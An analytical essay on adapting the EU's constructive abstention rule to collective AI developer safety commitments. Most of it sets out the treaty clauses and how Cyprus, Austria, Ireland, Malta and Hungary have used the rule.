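# Constructive abstention: letting an AI developer decline a shared safety commitment without blocking it

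## Vetoes, abstentions and free-riding in AI safety commitments

Constructive abstention lets one member of a group stay out of a joint decision without blocking it. The European Union has allowed this in its foreign policy since the late 1990s. A government that dislikes a decision can declare that it will not take part, and in return it accepts that the decision stands and agrees not to work against it. AI companies and the states that host them face a similar problem when one of them will not join a proposed safety measure that takes time or money.

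Suppose six frontier AI developers discuss a waiting period. After finishing a new model, each developer would wait sixty days before using it to help build the next one, while outside testers looked for dangerous behaviour. This would slow the developer's progress for those two months, because AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building their successors. Five of the developers are willing to adopt the measure, but the sixth, F, is not. Perhaps its managers think the tests are useless, or suspect that the others want to slow down a rival that is catching up.

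The effect of F's refusal on the other five depends on what the six have agreed about refusals. If they have agreed to act together or not at all, F blocks the measure and nobody waits. If they have agreed nothing, F can decline without taking on any duty. The five go ahead, while F trains at full speed and may lobby against the waiting period or sell its faster releases to the five's customers. The remaining possibility is that F abstains on terms. It declares that it will not observe the sixty days, accepts that the five have a valid commitment among themselves, and promises not to obstruct them, for instance by campaigning against the measure or helping one of the five to dodge it. The terms might also require something of F in exchange, such as admitting the same testers without the delay.

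For anyone who wants the measure, F abstaining on terms is better than F blocking it, because five developers wait where otherwise none would, but it is worse than F signing. Nobody can be sure which of the two an abstention replaces. A respectable way to stay out may save a commitment that F would have blocked, but it may also tempt away a developer that would have signed reluctantly. If F would otherwise have simply walked away, the value of its abstention depends on the terms, because a promise not to obstruct is worth little from a company that had neither the means nor the wish to obstruct.

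### Unanimity and two ways of abstaining

A veto is one party's formal power to stop a decision for everybody. Each member has this power under unanimity, the rule that a decision fails if any member votes against it. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member governments decide together, about 80% of legislative work needs only a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council must be unanimous on matters that governments consider sensitive, including foreign policy, and each state has a veto right on these matters, according to the Council's *voting system* page.

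A government that neither supports nor opposes a proposal can abstain. When a decision requires unanimity, a plain abstention does not block it, but the abstaining government must still apply it like everyone else.

Under constructive abstention, an EU government that adds a formal declaration to its abstention need not apply the decision, but it must accept that the decision commits the EU as a whole. *Abstention, constructive (positive abstention)*, an entry in the EU's online law library, EUR-Lex, gives this definition and the example of a proposal to condemn the actions of a country outside the EU. The treaty also requires the abstaining government not to act against what the others have decided.

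The rule dates from the Treaty of Amsterdam, which the member states signed in 1997. The Irish Times' *Common Foreign And Security Policy (CFSP)* described it as a way round the veto for a government that objects to a policy, but not strongly enough to stop it. A companion piece, *Qualified majority voting extended*, noted that the treaty never uses the term "constructive abstention". Governments kept unanimity in foreign policy, and CVCE, a Luxembourg archive and research centre on European integration, judged that the new provision affected it only marginally.

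Developers have no such council. F has no formal vote, so strictly speaking it has no veto to give up and cannot abstain. It may still hold a de facto veto, meaning the power to stop or dilute a commitment without any formal right to do so, if the other five refuse to wait unless F does too. The European rule presupposes a body that makes decisions in the name of all its members. A group of companies would first have to create something similar, even if they only wrote down how many of them must sign before the commitment takes effect.

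### What the hold-out gains

The five might make their own restraint depend on F's because they fear free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's effort or restraint without contributing a share. Suppose ten households share a private road and need a snow plough that costs €900 a winter. If all ten pay, each pays €90. If one refuses, the other nine can still have the road cleared for €100 each, and the tenth uses it for free, since the plough cannot sensibly clear the road for only nine houses. Every household can make the same calculation, and if enough of them refuse to pay, the road will not be cleared.

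A safety commitment among developers resembles the snow plough in one respect. If the waiting period lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt the public and the whole industry, F shares in the lower risk, as the tenth household shares in the clear road. The analogy breaks down in two ways. First, F competes with the companies that are paying and ships while they wait, so they lose customers and technical ground on top of what they spend on tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a study of how well current AI governance works, argues that AI companies' safety promises in general tend to erode under this pressure, because rivals can undercut companies that spend on safety. Second, F may itself cause the accident that the others are trying to avoid if it races ahead without testing, whereas the tenth household does not add to the snow.

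Constructive abstention does nothing about any of this by itself. In its barest form, it formally permits free-riding, because an abstainer that owes the others only non-interference keeps its money and its lead while still benefiting from the shared safety. Whether it does more than legitimize free-riding depends on what an abstainer must do, pay or forgo that a participant need not. If abstainers owe nothing extra, developers who would have joined may opt out, but if they owe too much, F has no reason to abstain when it can walk away with no obligations, unless the five control something F wants.

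### Voluntary promises at the end of 2026

A collective safety commitment is a safety measure that several developers or states undertake together. In one of the broadest so far, sixteen companies at a May 2024 summit in Seoul promised to publish policies for keeping severe risks from their most advanced models at an acceptable level. Four more companies have joined since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, listed twelve developers with such a policy, so at least eight of the twenty had none at the time of that count. A company that has signed but not yet published a policy has neither blocked the commitment nor abstained from it, and the other signatories have no agreed way of dealing with it.

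Rost assessed the Seoul promises, the commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023, and three developers' own safety policies as a single arrangement, and found that it failed four of six tests drawn from political theory. On accountability, Rost found that the companies reported on themselves and that no outside body could demand a justification or impose a consequence. These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost acknowledges, and some of the facts have since changed. Dario Amodei, who heads the developer Anthropic, reported in November that the company had begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Such evaluators make it harder to break a promise unnoticed, but they don't settle whether a developer is penalized for breaking one, and the law covers only some of what developers do. California,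 for example, requires developers of frontier models to report incidents, but Rost points out that its statute gives nobody authority over whether they deploy a model.

Companies have also found it easy to take back their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risks, and Axios noted that several of the reviewers share its worries, though they worked largely from public policies and company disclosures. Each company had made these commitments on its own. If they had been parts of a joint commitment, each revision would have been an undeclared exit, and the remaining companies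 would have had to work out what obligations the departing company still had to them.

Leaders of the same companies have begun to ask for limits on the pace of AI that depend on others joining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) distinguished three steps: one that Anthropic would take alone, one that needs coordination among developers in democratic countries, and one that needs governments worldwide. Amodei argued that coordination gives developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may outstrip people, and argued that without shared rules cautious developers would fall behind. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) observed that they did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer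 that ignored the rules. If a limit makes sense to each developer only when all of them keep it, a single hold-out can defeat it.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long, under a law that would bind every frontier developer, according to Parekh's newsletter post on the plan, *AI* (2026). Fear of free-riding would produce this kind of gap, so the figures give a rough idea of how much rivals matter. There may be other reasons for the gap, since a company testing a new procedure might well start with a shorter wait.

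### Has anyone proposed the device for AI?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed constructive abstention by name for a commitment among AI developers or an AI treaty, although much has been written about such agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023. It concentrated on risk thresholds, regulations, types of agreement and five supporting processes: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification and incentives. A status for parties that stay out on agreed terms is not among those themes.

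The nearest discussion concerns exit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines the conditions under which an agreement might relax or end. One option is to have no such condition, which follows if one believes that nobody should ever build AI above a certain level. The paper cites the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 56 of the Convention, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no provision for termination or withdrawal, unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Exit differs from abstention because a state that exits was once bound by the measure, while an abstainer is never bound by it but is obliged from the start not to obstruct the others. Still, Article 56 suggests that drafters who want to permit an intermediate status such as abstention should write it into the text, because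 treaty law does not readily infer a way out when the treaty doesn't provide one.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, includes a duty not to obstruct, as constructive abstention does, but gives no protected status to states that stay out. Article I forbids signatories to build superintelligence. It does not oblige them to enforce the ban on non-signatories, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that they must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to that end. This duty closely resembles the European one, except that it falls on states that have joined. Signatories may use sanctions and asset restrictions against non-signatories and, where other methods fail, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. The full draft,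 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also requires a withdrawing state to show that it is unable to build dangerous AI.

MIRI's strictness follows from its premise that one project anywhere could plausibly lead to human extinction. If that is right, tolerating even one outsider defeats the treaty's purpose, and the treaty cannot allow abstention. That premise does not apply to every safety measure. Outside audits of five developers still catch faults in those developers' models if F abstains, so the audits keep much of their value. A cap on capabilities, however, may lose most of its value once F exceeds it. Any case for constructive abstention in AI would therefore have to be made separately for each measure.

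With no proposal to examine, that case has to draw on related evidence. The EU rule has a legal text and a record of use, but it applies to governments bound together in a union, and AI developers have much less in common. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when one abstention makes cooperation break down and when the rest will carry on, but their answers are only as good as the costs and benefits they assume. Companies and governments have also declined actual AI commitments, but they had no abstention clause to invoke, so their conduct has to be compared with a standard that nobody had set for them at the time.

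## How the European Union's rule works, clause by clause

European governments wrote the rule at a conference that reviewed the EU's foreign policy provisions, as its founding Maastricht Treaty had called for. The conference opened in Turin in March 1996 and spent most of that year taking stock. The Dutch government, which held the chair in early 1997, concluded it in Amsterdam that June. Piris and Maganza, two Council lawyers who worked on the negotiations, wrote in *The Amsterdam Treaty* (1998) that constructive abstention was meant to reduce the risk of deadlock.

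*La toma de decisiones en el ámbito de la PESC* (Urrea Corres, 2002), a Spanish legal study of the rule, traces it to voting practices in the OECD, the Council of Europe and the European Community, and finds an early form of it in a declaration attached to the Maastricht Treaty. The Treaty of Amsterdam was the first to put the rule in the treaty text itself.

Ministers signed the new treaty on 2 October 1997, and it took effect on 1 May 1999. The rule is Article J.13 in the text that CVCE's *Treaty of Amsterdam* (1997) reproduces. It became Article 23 when the governments renumbered the treaty, and it has been part of Article 31(1) of the Treaty on European Union since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in 2009. The wording of an abstainer's duties has stayed the same, but the blocking threshold, the number or weight of abstainers at which the decision fails, has changed.

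The rule applies only when a foreign policy decision needs unanimity. Pomorska and Wessel (2021), in *Qualified Majority Voting in CFSP*, point out that unanimity here means the absence of vetoes, so a decision can be unanimous even if several governments did not vote for it. A government that abstains constructively gives up its veto on that decision only.

The Council takes some foreign policy decisions by qualified majority, for example when it implements an earlier decision. The commentator Claus-Dieter Ehlermann thought governments might be able to abstain constructively from these decisions too. Urrea Corres and most other writers disagree. A majority decision binds even the states that voted against it, so they think it would be absurd if a state could escape by merely abstaining. Instead, the treaty gives governments an "emergency brake", which lets them prevent the vote by citing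 "vital and stated reasons of national policy".

### The declaration and the release

A government makes its declaration when it abstains. Without a declaration, the abstention is an ordinary one. The treaty doesn't prescribe what the declaration should contain, and the other governments cannot refuse it. In *Simple Abstention and Constructive Abstention in the Context of International Economic Sanctions*, Bartoloni (2022) reads the declaration as a chance for a government to explain its position, with no duty to do so. Staying out of a unanimous decision is therefore easier than pulling the emergency brake on a majority vote, for which a government must give reasons.

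Governments may still want to give reasons. Pomorska and Wessel suggest that a state that sets out its objections in a declaration may convince its voters that it has not abandoned national values. That would matter most to a government that dislikes a policy but is even more reluctant to block it.

In return for the declaration, the state "shall not be obliged to apply the decision". This is simple when the decision calls for money or soldiers, but harder for sanctions, because the Council imposes them in two steps. It first adopts a foreign policy decision, which needs unanimity. Then, under a different treaty, it adopts a regulation, which needs only a qualified majority and binds companies directly. A state that abstained constructively at the first step could be free of an import ban under the decision but subject to the same ban under the regulation. Bartoloni argues that the release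 should cover both, citing the 2020 *Bank Refah* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice stressed that judicial protection against sanctions had to be coherent whichever act imposed them. But the Court had treated the two acts as autonomous in the earlier *Bank Melli* case, and the treaty does not settle the matter.

### Accepting the decision and keeping out of its way

The abstaining state "shall accept that the decision commits the Union". The policy is therefore that of the whole EU, and the abstainer cannot tell outsiders that it belongs only to the other 26 members. Bartoloni cites a commentary by Ramses Wessel and René Böttner, who concluded that an abstainer, though not obliged to carry out the decision, does not entirely escape its binding effect.

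Lawyers have disagreed about whether such an abstention should be called constructive. Hanspeter Neuhold thought "destructive" was the better word, because every state applies the decision after an ordinary abstention, but the abstaining state does not after a constructive one. Urrea Corres replied that constructive abstention spares a reluctant state from using its veto, and compared the resulting relationship to a non-aggression pact. Neuhold was comparing constructive abstention with ordinary abstention, while Urrea Corres was comparing it with a veto. The right comparison depends on what the abstaining government would otherwise have done.

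Under the next clause, the non-obstruction duty, the abstainer must refrain, "in a spirit of mutual solidarity", from any action "likely to conflict with or impede" what the Union does on the basis of the decision. In November 1997, a British opposition MP asked whether this would prevent an abstaining country from acting alone. Doug Henderson, who had signed the treaty for Britain less than eight weeks earlier, told the UK Parliament (1997) that it would not, so long as the country's action was unlikely to conflict with the Union's. He added that any member could block such a decision instead of abstaining if its interests were at stake.

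Suppose the EU sends police trainers to a country outside the Union and one government abstains. On Henderson's reading, that government could run its own aid programme there. It plainly could not pay local officials to keep the trainers out. It is less clear whether its foreign minister could tell the host government that the mission is a mistake. Under the rule's wording, the test is an action's likely effect, so good intentions would be no defence, and a speech might break the rule if the host took it seriously.

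Some decisions become less effective if even one state does not apply them. In Bartoloni's example, if a state declines to pay for a military assistance measure, the others can still carry it out. But if it declines to apply an import ban, the banned goods can enter through its ports and then move freely through the EU's internal market. The abstainer would have to compensate for the gap to honour its duty, or the other states would have to restrict trade with it. Bartoloni concludes that the duty may become so heavy that the abstainer ends up applying the sanctions in practice. A joint cap on AI capabilities would raise the same difficulty.

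The participants, in turn, "shall respect" the abstainer's position. Urrea Corres takes this to rule out pressure on a state that is considering abstaining, and political reprisals or legal disadvantages for one that has abstained. On that reading, the participants could not charge a state for staying out. But the clause mentions neither pressure nor reprisals, so it could also be read more narrowly, as requiring only that the participants not treat the abstainer as if it had agreed.

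### When the abstainers defeat the decision

Urrea Corres explains that the decision needs a critical mass of states behind it because it commits the whole Union. The treaty ensures this by limiting declared abstentions.

In 1999 the limit was "more than one third" of the Council's weighted votes. The 15 member states had 87 votes in total. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had 10 each, Spain had 8, and the ten smaller states shared the remaining 39. One third of 87 is 29, so the abstainers needed 30 votes to block a decision. Three of the largest states could therefore block one by abstaining, but two of them and Spain, with 28 votes, could not. Urrea Corres puts the blocking figure at 29, but that is exactly one third, and the treaty required more.

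The present rule uses states and people instead of weighted votes. A decision fails if the declared abstainers make up at least one third of the member states and those states contain at least one third of the EU's population. With 27 members and roughly 450 million people, the two conditions are:

abstaining states ≥ 27 ÷ 3 = 9

population of those states ≥ 450 million ÷ 3 = 150 million

Both must hold. The following examples use rounded recent population figures.

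| Declared abstainers | States | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and the seven smallest states | 9 | about 163 million (36%) | Decision fails |
| Germany and the eight smallest states | 9 | about 98 million (22%) | Decision stands |
| The eight most populous states | 8 | about 346 million (77%) | Decision stands |

The two groups of nine differ only in that Croatia replaces France. The last row shows that eight governments representing more than three quarters of the EU's people could stay out, and the other nineteen could still commit the Union.

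Duval (2026), in *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks*, urges governments to use the rule more and describes it as a "super-qualified majority" of two thirds of the states representing two thirds of the population. The treaty requires less than that, as the last row of the table shows. The treaty also sets no minimum number of votes in favour, because ordinary abstentions do not count towards the limit.

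The change of formula made it harder for abstainers to defeat a decision together, since three large states could once do it and now at least nine states must abstain. Each of them can still vote against, so the threshold matters only when many governments want to stay out and none wants to cast a veto. If eight states with more than 150 million people have already declared their abstentions, the ninth state's choice alone decides whether the decision takes effect. That state can no longer stay out and let the others proceed, so it must either block the decision or accept that it has to apply it.

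### Who pays

Article 41(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out who pays for foreign policy. The EU budget covers the administrative costs, and normally the operating costs too. Every member contributes to that budget, so a state that abstains from a civilian mission still helps to pay for it. The main exception is operations with military or defence implications. The member states pay for these directly, in proportion to their gross national product unless they unanimously agree otherwise, and an abstaining state is exempt only if it has made a formal declaration.

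A state that produces 5% of the EU's combined gross national product owes €5 million towards a €100 million military operation if it votes in favour or abstains without a declaration. If it abstains with a declaration, it owes nothing, and the other states must cover the €5 million, which raises each of their bills by about 5.3%. If the operation makes a shipping route safer, the abstaining state's ships can use the route like anyone else's.

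The EU rule therefore places few burdens on a state that abstains, and for military operations abstaining costs less than taking part. Filip Tuytschaever, whom Urrea Corres quotes, remarked of such operations that "political solidarity does not extend to operational financial solidarity". Neither Article 31 nor Article 41 obliges the abstaining state to contribute something else in exchange. The state also keeps its vote on later decisions, including those about the same country or conflict.

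The terms may be this generous in order to discourage vetoes. A veto costs a government no money, so if abstaining carried a substantial charge, a reluctant government could avoid it by voting no, and the others would lose the whole decision. This explanation is inferred from the structure of the rule, and the negotiators are not known to have argued it. Abstaining may still cost a government a good deal when the measure is something like an import ban, because of the duty not to obstruct it.

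### What lawyers have criticized

The rule is vaguest about solidarity. University of Antwerp's *Crisis as Legal Catalyst* observes that the EU treaties appeal to solidarity in many fields but rarely define the obligations that follow from it. Article 31 is somewhat more specific because it names a duty to refrain from certain actions. But it provides no test for when an action is "likely" to impede the Union, and it does not specify how long the duty lasts.

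The duty also overlaps with one that every member already has. Article 11(2) of the *Consolidated Version of the Treaty on European Union* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1997) required member states to support the common foreign policy "actively and unreservedly" and avoid anything contrary to the Union's interests. Urrea Corres treats the abstainer's duty as a special case of the general principle of loyal cooperation. This makes the clause easier to interpret within the EU, where lawyers can draw on a body of practice. If the same words were copied into an agreement between parties who owe each other no general loyalty, there would be much less law and practice to support them.

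There is also no judge to apply them. Article 11(2) left it to the Council to ensure compliance, so ministers had to police one another. The Court of Justice has little jurisdiction over foreign policy, which Giegerich, in *The Rule of Law, Fundamental Rights*, treats as an obstacle to the EU's joining the European Convention on Human Rights. Bartoloni notes two exceptions: the Court can review the legality of sanctions, and it can enforce the boundary between foreign policy and the EU's other powers. Neither seems to let anyone sue a state for obstructing a decision on which it had abstained. The other governments can complain. They might also be less helpful when that state next wants something, but if Urrea Corres is right about reprisals, that option is doubtful.

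The treaty has no procedure for a state that abstains and later wants to join the decision. Urrea Corres notes that several of the EU's other opt-outs do include one. Urrea Corres argues that the state should still be able to ask the Council to include it, and that its willingness should be enough because there are no entry conditions to check. This is a sensible way to fill the gap, but it remains one scholar's proposal. The treaty also has no rule on whether a late joiner owes a share of the costs that the others have already met.

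Other critics worried more about overuse than about gaps in the text. Erwan Lannon warned that systematic abstention could produce a foreign policy "à la carte", in which each state picks the decisions it likes. This has not been the main problem so far, because governments have rarely used the rule.

### Other ways to stay out

A permanent opt-out exempts a state in advance from all decisions in a given field. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, the other governments agreed that Denmark need not take part in EU decisions with defence implications. According to Koutrakos (2017), in *Foreign policy between opt-outs and closer cooperation*, Denmark did not vote on these decisions, carry them out or pay for the operations, and it undertook not to prevent the others from developing their cooperation. The Council needed unanimity only among the other members. Denmark needed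 another referendum, held in 2022, to give up the opt-out. By contrast, Koutrakos describes constructive abstention as an ad hoc opt-out, which a state uses for one decision at a time and only after considering that decision on its merits.

Enhanced cooperation lets a group of at least nine member states use the EU's institutions to cooperate more closely among themselves when the rest do not wish to join. The resulting measures bind only the participants, whereas a decision with constructive abstainers commits the Union as a whole. In foreign policy, the group needs the Council's unanimous permission, so an unwilling state can still prevent the others from starting. Other states can join after the cooperation has started. As Koutrakos explains, a state that wants to join notifies the Council, which checks whether it meets the conditions. If the state does not meet them, the Council must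 tell it what to do and set a deadline for re-examining the request.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has a simpler version in Article 6 of its 1960 convention. Its members normally decide by mutual agreement, but an abstention does not invalidate a decision, which then applies only to the other members. The abstaining member need not declare anything and has no specific duty under Article 6 to avoid interfering with the others' action. The article also sets no number of abstentions that would block a decision. Urrea Corres lists the OECD among the models for the European rule. The Europeans kept the release from the decision but added obligations for the abstaining state and a limit on how many states could claim the release.

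### No Union to commit

Under Article 1 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the member states establish a Union and "confer competences" on it to pursue aims they share. The Union has its own budget, diplomats and legal existence. An abstaining government makes a real concession when it accepts that a decision commits the Union, because an organization it belongs to and helps fund will act on a policy it declined to support.

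If five AI developers adopt a sixty-day waiting period, only those five have promised anything. Another developer, F, can acknowledge that their promise is valid, but F gives up almost nothing by doing so, since no organization will act in F's name or spend F's money. A trade association might announce the policy on behalf of its members, but it would not control how they train their models. States that signed an AI treaty could come closer to the European arrangement if they set up an organization with its own powers.

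The bargain at the centre of the rule also depends on having a Union. The declaration releases a European government from a decision it would otherwise have to apply, but F has no such obligation. If the five want F to promise not to obstruct them, they will have to offer something other than release.

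## How governments have used the rule, and why they often prefer a veto

Cyprus is the only government known to have used constructive abstention before 2022. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine then forced the EU to decide repeatedly on military aid, and Austria, Ireland, Malta and Hungary began to use it too. Hungary, unlike the other four, alternated between abstaining and blocking decisions about the same war.

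### Cyprus and the Kosovo mission

On 4 February 2008 the EU set up EULEX Kosovo, a civilian mission to support the police, courts and customs service in Kosovo, then a UN-administered province of Serbia. The mission's founding text, *Council Joint Action 2008/124/CFSP* (2008), starts from the 1999 Security Council resolution on Kosovo. It does not mention independence, which Kosovo declared thirteen days later.

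Cyprus abstained, which let the mission go ahead. It had its own reason to oppose secession, because a breakaway Turkish Cypriot state that only Turkey recognizes controls the north of the island. A week after the decision, its foreign minister, Erato Kozakou-Marcoullis, said Cyprus would "never recognize a unilateral declaration of independence outside the U.N. framework", according to iiab.live's encyclopedia entry *Cyprus–Kosovo relations*.

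Abstaining probably saved Cyprus little or no money, since abstainers still help pay for civilian missions, but it let Cyprus tolerate the mission without voting for it. Cyprus does not seem to have obstructed EULEX afterwards. The Council has extended the mission several times, and Cyprus could have vetoed any extension but did not. Four other EU countries also refuse to recognize Kosovo, and all of them supported the mission in 2008 instead of abstaining.

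### Neutral states and weapons for Ukraine

In March 2021 the Council of the EU created the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU budget that can pay for weapons for other countries' armies. Because this was awkward for the EU's militarily neutral members, Ireland and several like-minded states insisted during the negotiations on a provision for abstaining from lethal aid, according to a briefing from the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2022). Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO, also reserved the right to abstain. In a statement the Council recorded when it set up the fund, Sweden said that this right did not depend on the special character of its defence policy, and that it would assess the risks case by case.

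The governments first needed the provision on 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion. Their ambassadors approved one decision to supply Ukraine with lethal equipment and another to provide non-lethal support. Austria, Ireland and Malta, but not Sweden, filed formal declarations on the lethal equipment. The Council of the EU's *Extraordinary meetings of the Permanent Representatives Committee* (2022) reproduces the declarations in full. Austria called the decision "sensitive for the specific character of her security and defence policy". It promised not to impede the EU's action and offered to pay an additional amount towards non-sensitive aid for Ukraine. Malta promised a "corresponding contribution" to non-lethal aid, and Ireland said it would prefer to contribute to the non-lethal decision instead.

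The three states therefore avoided paying for weapons, but they did not keep the money. A state whose share of a €100 million arms package is 2% still pays €2 million, but for something like fuel or medical supplies. Austria and Malta described their payments as voluntary. Hungary's later declarations, however, cite articles of the fund's own rules for the same kind of contribution, which suggests that abstainers were obliged to pay. The treaty does not require such payments. The Peace Facility added them, which removed most of the financial advantage of abstaining.

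Austria, Ireland and Malta held this position as the war continued. In April 2023 they abstained from an extension of the weapons decision, as the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure for the adoption of Council Decision* (2023) records, and in May they abstained from a measure to supply ammunition. They again offered to pay for other aid, and nothing in these records suggests that they obstructed the deliveries. In a declaration published by the Council of the EU, Austria also abstained when the EU agreed to send lethal equipment to Moldova, so it evidently objected to supplying weapons and not to helping Ukraine.

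A government with milder reservations can vote in favour and attach a statement. Greece did this on the ammunition measure in May 2023, according to a second Council of the EU notice, also titled *End of written procedure for the adoption of Council Decision* (2023). Greece declared that the measure's terms set no precedent for the European defence industry, and reserved the right to object later if companies from certain outside countries took part. It still had to pay its share. This option may help explain why formal abstentions are rare, since it lets a government register a complaint while still voting with the others.

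### Hungary abstains, and then loses a vote

On 17 October 2022 the Council agreed to a two-year, €106.7 million mission to train Ukrainian soldiers on EU territory. Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, announced that Hungary had abstained constructively and would send neither trainers nor money, as Hungarian Politics' *Hungary the only EU country not to support training mission* (2022) reported. In a video message that day he argued against "anything leading to escalation", according to the Lokmat Times' *Hungary stays out of EU Ukraine military training mission* (2022). Yet Hungary voted at the same meeting for new subsidies for arms transports to Ukraine, which made its distinction between acceptable and unacceptable aid harder to follow than Austria's.

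The abstention caused little trouble. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2022) list the mission among the items ministers approved without debate, and the Council launched it four weeks later (Council of the EU, 2022).

By April 2023 Hungary had joined the three neutral states in abstaining from lethal aid. In *Hungary will not participate in the arms transfers to Ukraine*, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade said Hungary would not supply ammunition but would not prevent others from doing so. In its declarations Hungary reserved the right to choose, or to propose, the measure that would receive its money instead. Unlike Austria and Malta, Hungary and Ireland did not repeat the promise not to impede the others. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the treaty imposes the duty whether or not the abstainer mentions it.

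The duty covers only action based on the decision in question. In May 2023, within weeks of abstaining on ammunition, Hungary held up a further €500 million for military aid from the same fund. It wanted Ukraine to take the Hungarian bank OTP off a list of companies that Ukraine accused of sponsoring the war. Hungary broke no promise, since the €500 million needed a separate decision, which it could still veto. But the other governments could not infer from its abstentions that it would not block other decisions.

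A year later, Hungary lost some of that power because it had abstained. On 21 May 2024 the Council adopted two decisions on using the profits from frozen Russian assets to support Ukraine. Hungary voted for the rules that directed the profits to Ukraine, but constructively abstained from the decision on how to allocate them. In June the committee that runs the Peace Facility assigned the first instalment to the Ukrainian armed forces. It found that Hungary could not vote on this because it had abstained in May. Szijjártó complained that the EU was breaking its own rules. Telex's *EU approves new military aid to Ukraine without Hungary's consent* (2024) reports that officials had given a somewhat different explanation at the time. They traced the exclusion to an abstention in March, and argued that the committee could proceed because the money did not come from EU taxpayers.

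Hungary sued, claiming that the committee had violated the voting rules and the equality of the member states. On 9 September 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Hungary was right. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026), the court had no jurisdiction over the allocation because it involved political and strategic choices in foreign policy. Hungary could appeal on points of law, but the committee's decision stands unless an appeal succeeds.

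The treaty's abstention clause does not take away an abstainer's vote on how the others carry out a decision. Excluding abstainers from that vote makes some sense, since a state released from a policy should not be able to stop it at the next step. But it also makes abstaining less attractive to a government that wants to keep its leverage, which now has reason to fear that one abstention will lose it several later vetoes.

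### What a veto can buy

Abstaining only spares a government the burden of taking part, but threatening a veto can win it concessions worth as much as the other governments would pay to prevent the veto. Suppose that 26 governments value a mission at €100 million in total, and that taking part would cost the remaining government €5 million. Abstaining would save that government €5 million. If it credibly threatened to block the mission instead, it could demand concessions worth up to €100 million, even if it only mildly disliked the mission. The others might offer money, drop an investigation or soften an unrelated policy.

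But the threat fails if the other governments believe that the government making it wants the mission too, and governments that face repeated threats will look for ways around the member making them. Hungary's exclusion from the June 2024 vote may be an example.

Governments can also threaten a veto and then agree to abstain in return for concessions. In March 2024 the EU added €5 billion to the Peace Facility for Ukraine, with Hungary abstaining constructively. Daily News Hungary's *No veto* reported that Szijjártó called a change in the fund's rules, exempting Hungary from financing arms deliveries, "the price" of not blocking the money. Hungary still had to contribute about €50 million, but it could decide how the money was used. The Budapest Business Journal's *European Peace Facility Top-up Cleared With Hungary's 'Constructive Abstention'* reported that it mentioned limiting migration,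 stabilizing the Sahel region of Africa and supporting the Western Balkans. Austria and Malta had redirected their money to other aid for Ukraine, whereas Hungary could spend its contribution on purposes unrelated to Ukraine.

Governments can therefore sometimes trade an abstention. Hungary could have used its veto, but it abstained as its side of a bargain. Once a government has abstained, it has nothing left to trade on that decision, so one that expects a better offer later will do better to wait.

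The rule also does not cover everything that governments block. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy* (2023) found that unanimity had obstructed action on human rights as well as sanctions and missions, and some of this action consists only of statements. In August 2026 Slovenia blocked a joint EU statement criticizing Israel's plans for settlements in the E1 area of the West Bank, according to Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (2026). Ministers noted in an earlier article, published by the German Federal Foreign Office, that such statements require consensus in practice even though there is no formal vote. Without a vote, a government cannot formally abstain, and it would gain little by doing so because a statement in the name of all 27 members contains no obligation that it could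 be released from.

### The €90 billion loan

In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027. The EU would borrow the money on the financial markets, guaranteed by its own budget. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic did not want to share the liability. The leaders settled on enhanced cooperation, a procedure that binds only participating states, and agreed that the guarantee would not affect the three countries' financial obligations.

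Constructive abstention was unavailable because the loan was financial assistance, not a decision under the EU's foreign policy rules. But an exemption gave the three countries much the same option, letting them stay out and pay nothing while the other 24 went ahead. If reluctance to pay had been the only obstacle, the exemption should have removed it.

However, the loan needed more than one legal act. Before the EU budget could guarantee the borrowing, all 27 governments had to agree to amend the regulation that governs the EU's long-term budget. Hungary was outside the loan but could still veto this step. Early in 2026 its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, did so because of a dispute with Ukraine over the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil to Hungary. Liboreiro (2026), in *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy*, described the dispute as unrelated to the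 loan, which the EU's leaders had personally agreed. Euractiv mentions guarantees about the pipeline among the concessions Hungary had used its influence over EU decisions to obtain.

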